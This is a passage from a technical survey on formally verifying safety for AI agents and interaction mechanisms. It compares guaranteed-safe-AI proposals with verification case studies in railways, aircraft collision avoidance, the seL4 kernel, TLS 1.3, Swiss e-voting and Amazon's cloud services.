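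In this example, compliance isn't an agent's best choice when the other agent charges the high price, so the proof establishes less than Pierucci and colleagues claim when they write that compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy. A fine above 8 would make the cartel unprofitable for these two sellers, but a larger cartel may have more to gain. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so checking only the 45 pairs wouldn't be enough.

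An institution can therefore be verified once for any number of agents only if there is a proof that agents do better by complying, however many there are and whatever coalitions they form. An auction needs the same kind of general proof when the number of bidders isn't fixed, but here the designer may also not know what the agents want. The owner of a suspended agent may also be able to start a new one with a clean record, in which case suspension barely penalizes the owner.

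### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go beyond verifying protocols and prove that an entire AI system won't cause unacceptable harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than an assurance that none will occur.

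The shield for Ann's purchasing program is a small example. Its world model contains the balance and the bank's fee, its specification is that the balance never falls below zero, and its verifier is a search through 22 combinations. The dispute is about how far this approach extends.

Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world will at best apply to rough approximations of it. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits an important route to harm. The overall limit is then slightly more than 1%, and getting it below 1% would require better evidence for the world model rather than a better proof.

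Some requirements are also hard to specify formally. "The balance never falls below zero" is easy to formalise, but "the agent never helps anyone do serious harm" is hard because it depends on what people do with the agent's answers. The low accuracy of translations into PDDL suggests that even much simpler requirements often lose their meaning when formalised.

Supporters reply that a world model needn't predict everything. It can leave uncertain matters open, as a checked protocol does with a language model's choices, and the proof then covers every possibility. They also point out that many useful systems work in narrow settings that engineers already model well. They add that AI could help write the models and proofs, which a verifier can check no matter who wrote them.

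Leaving behavior unspecified in the world model works well for a purchasing program that can only request amounts of money, but much less well for an agent that can e-mail anyone. If the world model allows recipients to do anything after reading a message, any message could lead to harm, so the verifier can't approve any. If the world model restricts what recipients may do, the guarantee depends on recipients actually behaving that way. Supporters have a strong case where the software limits what can happen, but they don't yet have a general way to set such restrictions for people.

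Restrictions on software can fail too. A proof that assumes agents are isolated no longer applies if they find a way to communicate.

In Britain, the research agency ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to develop tools for this kind of guarantee. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. They also found no approach that catches all violations, raises no false alarms, scales to large systems, preserves the meaning of the requirements and leaves the agent useful. Existing guarantees cover narrower claims, such as that a protocol with seven agents and a limited number of waiting messages cannot deadlock.

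## Comparison with railways, aircraft, kernels, security protocols and e-voting

Engineers in other fields have been putting systems with similarly narrow guarantees into service since the 1990s. Six cases are useful for comparison: the driverless trains on a Paris metro line, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision, an operating system kernel, the protocol that secures web traffic, Internet voting in Switzerland, and Amazon's cloud services. For each case, the comparison covers what the engineers modeled, which property they proved, which tests the proof replaced, what it cost, and what failed or stayed unproved.

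### Trains and a kernel

*25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) describes how the Paris transport operator RATP began by modelling the existing code of a train control system in a mathematical notation called Z. Engineers found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989.

For the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, RATP had all the safety-critical software built with the B method, which uses proofs from the start. A programmer first writes an abstract description with conditions that must always hold, such as two trains never occupying the same section of track. The programmer then adds detail in steps, proving at each step that the conditions still hold. The last version is detailed enough for a program to translate it into ordinary code.

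According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B for line 14 and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. (Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada, perhaps because he counts more of the system.) After completing the proofs, they still ran functional, integration and on-site tests, but neither these tests nor the years of operation that followed revealed any bugs.

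The claim comes from the makers of the B tool. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), published by their company, CLEARSY, repeats it and adds that the software continues to guarantee the line's safety. The software may still contain an undiscovered bug, but a quarter of a century without a known one is a strong record for a program of this size.

The kernel is the part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and when each may run. Researchers proved in Isabelle that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as its abstract specification prescribes. The kernel therefore never crashes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

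Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel, reports that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof per verified line of code. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years. That includes a lot of new research and tool development, so a second kernel of the same kind should take less work. By comparison, the second-price auction took 404 lines of Isabelle in total.

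The original paper, *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct. The assembly and start-up code make up about a fifth of the kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the kernel's binary matches its C code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. They also proved that the kernel enforces access rights correctly.

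The seL4 project keeps test suites alongside its proofs, including one for performance. As evidence that proofs help in practice, the project cites an experiment in which researchers tested several compilers on randomly generated programs. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only compiler in which they found no wrongly translated code, after about six years of processor time.

### Advice to pilots

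Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace this system. ACAS X looks up its advice in a huge table, which a computer optimised to minimise both the chance of a near collision and the disturbance to pilots. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

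Nobody wrote the entries of this table by hand, so there was no reasoning behind them to check. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, approached it in three steps:

1. For each piece of advice, such as "do not climb", they worked out a formula C for the positions and speeds at which following it is safe.
2. They proved the formula correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion.
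3. They compared the table's advice with the formula at 648,591,384,375 points.

In simplified form, the theorem in step 2 is

C → [(advise; fly)\*] (|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100)

Here r and h are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. "Advise" keeps the current advice or chooses new advice that satisfies C, "fly" moves both aircraft, and the star allows any number of repetitions. The square brackets mean "after every execution". The formula means that if the aircraft start in a safe position and the system gives only advice that satisfies C, they never come too close.

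At 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, the table's advice didn't satisfy the formula although safer advice was available. The points aren't equally likely to occur in flight, so the share of encounters with unsafe advice may differ from 2.3%. The other 97.7% can't all be assumed safe, because they include situations in which no advice could be proved safe.

#### An instruction that causes a near collision

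In one counterexample, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. Another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, is descending at the same rate. They approach each other horizontally at 180 feet per second, so one will be directly above the other after about 22 seconds. If neither pilot changes course, the first aircraft will by then have climbed 1,111 feet and the other will have descended to 89 feet above the first one's starting height, so they will pass more than 1,000 feet apart.

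The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, which takes about six seconds, and the aircraft climbs another 155 feet in that time. After 22 seconds, the two aircraft are less than 70 feet apart vertically, with one almost directly above the other.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers started improving the estimate. The counterexamples also became test cases for simulations, so in this case the proof led to more testing. Both steps were possible because the system was checked during development. Other researchers later trained a neural network to imitate a simplified table of this kind, then used a checker for neural networks to find thousands of cases where the network gave unsafe advice.

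#### What the formula leaves out

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are probably false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows one piece of advice forever, while the real system can correct its advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proofs to cover later advice. The comparison also checks only the table's grid points. Between grid points, ACAS X calculates a weighted average of the neighbouring entries, which can produce advice that none of them contains.

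The most important assumption for a comparison with mechanisms is that the other aircraft flies straight on, with no pilot who reacts and no collision avoidance system of its own. Suppose Ann and Ben fly towards each other and both decide to pass underneath. Each descent would be safe if the other aircraft kept its height, but together they lead to a collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) replaces the earlier models with games because two well-meaning pilots with different views of the situation may interfere with each other. Alur and colleagues took the same step when they moved from closed to open systems.

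### Protocols that attackers can join

A web browser and a server use TLS to agree on secret keys and to confirm who is at the other end. For versions up to 1.2, the protocol's working group mostly repaired it after someone had published an attack. After 2011, practical attacks became too frequent for this to work. When the group began drafting version 1.3 in 2014, it invited researchers to analyse the drafts before release.

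In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled the protocol's tenth draft together with a planned feature that lets a server ask a client to identify itself later in the connection. In October 2015 they found an attack that let an adversary impersonate a client, and posted it to the working group's mailing list. One reply noted that the result confirmed the need to change a calculation in the protocol before adding the feature. With earlier versions of TLS, such a discovery would have meant repairing software already in use around the world.

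*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues) models every way of setting up a connection in draft 21 of the protocol, with any number of connections at once. The attacker in the model can replay, insert, delete and change messages, and can also obtain some of the participants' keys. The paper uses Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, to prove, among other properties, that only the client and the server know the session keys.

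The work took about three months, most of which went into finding intermediate results that Tamarin could prove by itself. With these results, proving everything took about a week and could use 100 GB of memory. They also saved effort whenever the draft changed, because Tamarin could re-prove large parts of the argument automatically. The whole proof took much less effort than the kernel proof, partly because the model describes the protocol and not the programs that implement it.

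The model properly covers six of the eight properties that the draft required. It leaves out the protection of participants' identities, and it doesn't truly cover attacks that force participants to use weak encryption or an older version of TLS, because it assumes perfect encryption and contains no older versions. The second gap matters because attackers had used such downgrades against earlier versions of TLS.

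#### A client that can't tell whether the server accepted it

The analysis also revealed a problem that violates none of the listed requirements. A server may ask a client for a certificate, reject it and carry on without telling the client. Cremers and colleagues describe a server that stores data from identified clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client that has sent its certificate may assume that the server accepted it and start sending confidential data, which the server then writes to the insecure log.

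In auction terms, the client cannot distinguish acceptance from rejection, so its strategy cannot depend on which occurred. The working group decided not to change this in TLS 1.3, so an application that needs to know has to ask the server by other means. Whether that was the right decision depends on how many programmers know about this limitation, and Cremers and colleagues expect some to get it wrong.

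#### Swiss votes with forged proofs

Under Swiss law, an Internet voting system for political elections can be available to all voters only if voters can check that it recorded their votes correctly and auditors can check the count. Both checks must be reliable even if all but one of the servers in each group are dishonest. The rules also require public source code that anyone may study and write about.

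In the sVote system, each voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for every option. After voting, she sees the code for the option the servers received, so a manipulated browser that changes her vote shouldn't be able to display the code for the option she chose. Before the count, several servers take turns shuffling the encrypted votes, and each must publish a mathematical proof that it changed none of them.

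When the code of version 2.1 became public in 2019, the system was already far into certification. Outside reviewers soon found ways to forge the proofs. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) describes one for the shuffle. To prove that it shuffled honestly, a server commits to certain numbers before it reveals them. In a much simplified version, it commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and fixing the sum m + x·r, where x is a constant that nobody is supposed to know. If a server knows that x is 2, it can commit to 3 with r = 5 and later claim that it had committed to 7 with r = 3, since both sums are 13. This lets it alter votes and still produce a proof that passes. The system offered no evidence that its constants came from a source that kept x secret.

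Haines, Lewis and colleagues added several more in *How not to prove your election outcome*. One concerns the proof that a browser's encrypted vote matches the codes it asks for. In this proof, the browser answers a challenge that it calculates from its earlier messages. The calculation left out part of the statement being proved, so a manipulated browser could calculate the challenge first and then choose a false statement to fit it. The voter would see the right codes even though her browser had submitted a nonsense vote.

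This method of proof has a valid security proof for settings where the statement is fixed in advance, but in sVote the browser chooses the statement. In another, simpler discrepancy, the report containing the system's security proof described a correct method for proving that the servers decrypted the votes properly, while the protocol specification and the program used a different, faulty one.

Switzerland didn't use any version of sVote in the referendum of May 2019 or the federal elections that October. One of the weaknesses was also in version 1.0, which cantons had used in binding votes. Another was in a system used for a state election in New South Wales. Haines and colleagues credit the Swiss rules on public review for the discoveries, and think systems elsewhere, without such rules, are unlikely to be any safer.

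Independent experts reviewed a revised system in 2021, under draft rules that required two proofs of security, one symbolic and one cryptographic. They found the system much improved but incomplete. In several places, the program checked that a message had a valid signature but not whose signature it was. The specification also didn't define what should happen when the servers' records didn't match. The cryptographic proof treated three of the shuffling servers as one, so it couldn't represent an attack by one of them on the other two. The experts didn't think this attack would succeed under the system's assumptions about whom to trust, but the proof didn't support that conclusion.

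### From the model to the running code

The faulty decryption proof in sVote shows that a correct argument helps little if the program doesn't match it. Engineers connect a verified model to the code in three main ways: refinement, code generation and checking execution traces.

#### Refinement

Refinement means proving that a detailed version only behaves in ways that a more abstract version allows. It is how the seL4 researchers got from the specification to the C code. For the second-price auction, the abstract rule is "the price is the highest of the other bids". A program might start with a price of 0, go through the other bids and raise the price whenever it meets a higher one. The link between the two is a condition that holds after every step:

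after i bids, the price is the highest of the first i bids (or 0 if i = 0)

The condition is true at the start, each step preserves it, and when the program has read all the bids, the condition is the same as the abstract rule. The proof would fail at the last point for the faulty auction software that read only the first two rival bids, because with three or more rivals, the condition covers only two of them when the program stops.

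Refinement can also transfer a proof between two models. The safe regions for ACAS X have two descriptions. One refers to every future moment and is more convenient for proving safety, while the other needs only arithmetic on the current positions and speeds and is more convenient for checking the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses them as an example of how a proof about one version of a system can yield a proof about another.

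Mechanism designers have to be careful with refinement, because the usual definition lets the program drop behaviours that the model allows. This is harmless for a train controller, where the dropped behaviours are the designer's options, but in an auction some of them are the bidders' choices. A program that ignores every bid from Ben produces only executions that the model allows, since Ben could have chosen not to bid. The program still satisfies every safety property of the model, but Ben can no longer win. A designer therefore has to prove separately that the program preserves what each participant can do. Secrecy also needs a separate proof, because a program that leaks a secret can refine one that keeps it.

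#### Generating the code

In the B method, a program translates the last refinement of the design into Ada, which prevents errors from translating it by hand. The translator must be correct, and so must any handwritten code around its output. In Caminati and colleagues' auction, for example, the handwritten code that converts decimals is unverified.

#### Checking traces at Amazon

Refinement and code generation are hard to apply to a large system that hundreds of engineers change every week. Amazon's engineers have shown that it is feasible to model and check the design of such a system, then write the programs separately. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how they had used TLA+ in this way since 2011 to keep subtle but serious bugs out of the company's cloud services.

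*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes the practice ten years later. Many engineers had found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon therefore also uses P, a language in which a designer describes a system as state machines that exchange messages. P's *Case Studies* lists storage, database and computing services among its users. When Amazon changed the storage service S3 so that every read returns the latest write, engineers used P to find and remove several design errors before they reached customers.

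In 2023, Amazon added a tool called PObserve, which checks whether the P model allows the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs. A mismatch means that either the program or the model is wrong. The tool works on test runs and on the live service, for programs in any language, but like any monitor, it covers only the executions that occurred.

For a few components, Amazon goes further. Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, has two versions. Amazon proved security properties of one, which was written for verification. Customers use the other, a separate program in Rust, and Amazon runs both on the same inputs and compares the results. A mechanism designer could test the price calculation of an auction this way with little effort, because a program can generate millions of bids and compare the answers.

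Brooker and Desai don't give a total cost, but they describe benefits that offset it. For example, modeling a database protocol in P and TLA+ showed that it could confirm a change across several machines with one and a half network trips instead of two, without losing any safety property. Both work for Amazon, and their article includes no comparison with teams that didn't use formal methods.

### What certifiers accept

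The aviation software standard DO-178C has had a formal methods supplement, DO-333, since 2011. It lets manufacturers replace some of the reviews and tests required by the main standard with formal analysis. They must show that the method never confirms a false claim and must justify the assumptions behind each analysis. Some tests on the actual computer are still required, because analyzing the code can't establish that the hardware runs it properly.

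The 2011 edition of the European railway standard EN 50128 recommended formal methods for safety-related software and highly recommended them for the two most critical levels. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. National authorities decide whether to approve each system. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* describes a system that French authorities qualified on the basis of a proved model. The guarantee covers only situations in which no component fails.

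Both fields therefore accept a proof as evidence for specific claims and use other evidence for the rest. This division is harder to apply when the design is unfamiliar. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) calls the new algorithm behind ACAS X a significant challenge for certification and investigates probabilistic verification as a supplement to simulations.

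The Swiss draft rules are the closest equivalent for an interaction mechanism. They require the security proofs to refer directly to the protocol specification that programmers use to build the system. If a system met this requirement, a discrepancy like the one in sVote's decryption proof couldn't arise between the proof and the specification. It could still arise between the specification and the program, so public source code matters too.

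### The six cases side by side

| Case | What engineers modelled | Property | Effect on testing | Cost | What failed or stayed unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 | safety-critical train software | the code meets its safety conditions | later tests went ahead and found no bugs | over 110,000 lines of B | failures of hardware |
| ACAS X | two aircraft, one of which flies straight on | safe advice prevents near collisions | supplied new simulation tests | proofs, plus a comparison at 648.6 billion points | unsafe advice in the table; reactions of the other pilot |
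| seL4 | kernel, from specification to C code | the code follows the specification | test suites remain | about 25 person-years | hardware, assembly and start-up code |
| TLS 1.3 | draft protocol with an active attacker | secret keys, identity of the other side | came before release instead of repairs after attacks | about 3 months for draft 21 | downgrades, hidden identities; clients unsure of their status |
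| Swiss e-voting | voting protocol with partly dishonest servers | voters and auditors can detect manipulation | public review found what certification had missed | several years of redesign and review | forgeable proofs; gaps between proof, specification and code |
| Amazon | designs of cloud services | data stay correct despite failures | models also serve to judge test results and logs | no total published; training is a major obstacle | most programs have no full proof; overload that doesn't end |

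The amounts of work aren't directly comparable, because the proofs cover different amounts of the system. A proof about TLS messages took three months, while one that extends down to the C code took 25 person-years. A mechanism designer on a small budget can usually manage the first kind, and should then at least compare the logs with the model.

### What carries over to mechanisms

The method used for ACAS X suits mechanisms produced by optimisation, such as auctions designed by a neural network. The designer can prove a condition once and check every entry of the resulting table against it, without understanding how the network arrived at its prices. For an auction of one item, a suitable condition is that each bidder faces a price that depends only on the other bids, wins if she bids above it and loses if she bids below it. The auction that charged nothing for winning bids of 2/3 would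 fail, because Ann's price changes with her own bid. With ten bidders and ten possible bids each, the table has 10 billion entries, far fewer than the points checked for ACAS X.

Cremers and colleagues also published a copy of the TLS specification with notes beside the text showing how they modelled each part or why they left it out. Readers can see what the proof covers without learning Tamarin, and when the specification changes, the researchers know which part of the model to update. The rules of an auction or a protocol for AI agents are usually much shorter than the TLS specification, so writing such notes would take little work. The notes would also have to list actions left out of the model, such as payments between bidders.

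Error handling deserves more attention than its share of the rules suggests. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems in which 92% of catastrophic failures started with a minor error that the software handled wrongly. The silent rejection in TLS and the conflicting server records in Switzerland are the same sort of problem. An auction designer should model what happens when a payment bounces or a bid arrives twice.

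#### Overload without an attacker

Amazon's engineers also encountered a kind of failure that the usual safety and liveness properties don't describe well. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. Clients that get no answer within a second try again, making up to three attempts in total. A short interruption creates a queue several seconds long, and from then on every attempt times out before the server reaches it. The 80 new requests per second now cause 240 attempts per second, so the queue keeps growing. The server runs at full capacity but only processes attempts that have already timed out.

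Long after the interruption has ended and demand has returned to normal, the service still doesn't recover until demand falls below about 33 new requests per second. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important causes of outages in cloud systems and note that rules for retrying after a timeout can trigger them in most systems. A model that has only one client and one server, or that leaves out time, wouldn't reveal the problem. Amazon's engineers increasingly use simulations to look for it. Programs that bid or negotiate also retry when they get no answer, so a marketplace for AI agents could get stuck in the same way without anyone intending harm.

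#### Participants who adapt

The success of line 14 is the least transferable, because trains, unlike bidders, don't search for gaps in the rules.

A verified kernel resembles an interaction mechanism because its proof covers every request that the programs running on it may make, including hostile ones, just as the shield for Ann's purchasing program covers every amount. The kernel could therefore keep two bidders' programs out of each other's memory, but it couldn't stop the programs' owners from agreeing on a bid by telephone.

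Security protocols and e-voting are the closest cases because they assume participants who look for weaknesses. But they divide participants into honest ones, who follow the protocol, and attackers, who may do anything. The honest client and server in TLS both want to keep their keys secret, so neither needs a reason to follow the rules. Two honest bidders, however, compete for the same painting, and each wants the lowest price. A TLS-style proof would show that nobody can read or change Ann's bid on its way to the auctioneer. Checking whether she should bid what the painting is worth to her requires the equilibrium checks or incentive proofs described earlier. Researchers have also applied strategic logics to voting protocols, where a coercer may pay or threaten voters who could otherwise follow the rules.

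A useful way to deal with collusion, used in e-voting, is to state how much of it the system must withstand. In sVote, the codes that voters check were supposed to be reliable as long as at least one server in the group was honest. This claim was precise enough for reviewers to test, and Haines and colleagues refuted it by showing that a single dishonest server and a manipulated browser could together defeat the check. An auction designer can make a similar claim, for instance that no two bidders can gain by coordinating, and have a checker test every pair.

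Such a claim depends on the number of separate decision-makers, so the model has to match how people actually run the system. In the revised Swiss design, Swiss Post hosts three of the four shuffling servers and a canton hosts the fourth. Somebody who gained control of Swiss Post's computers could therefore control three servers, and the assumption that one server is honest would rest entirely on the canton.
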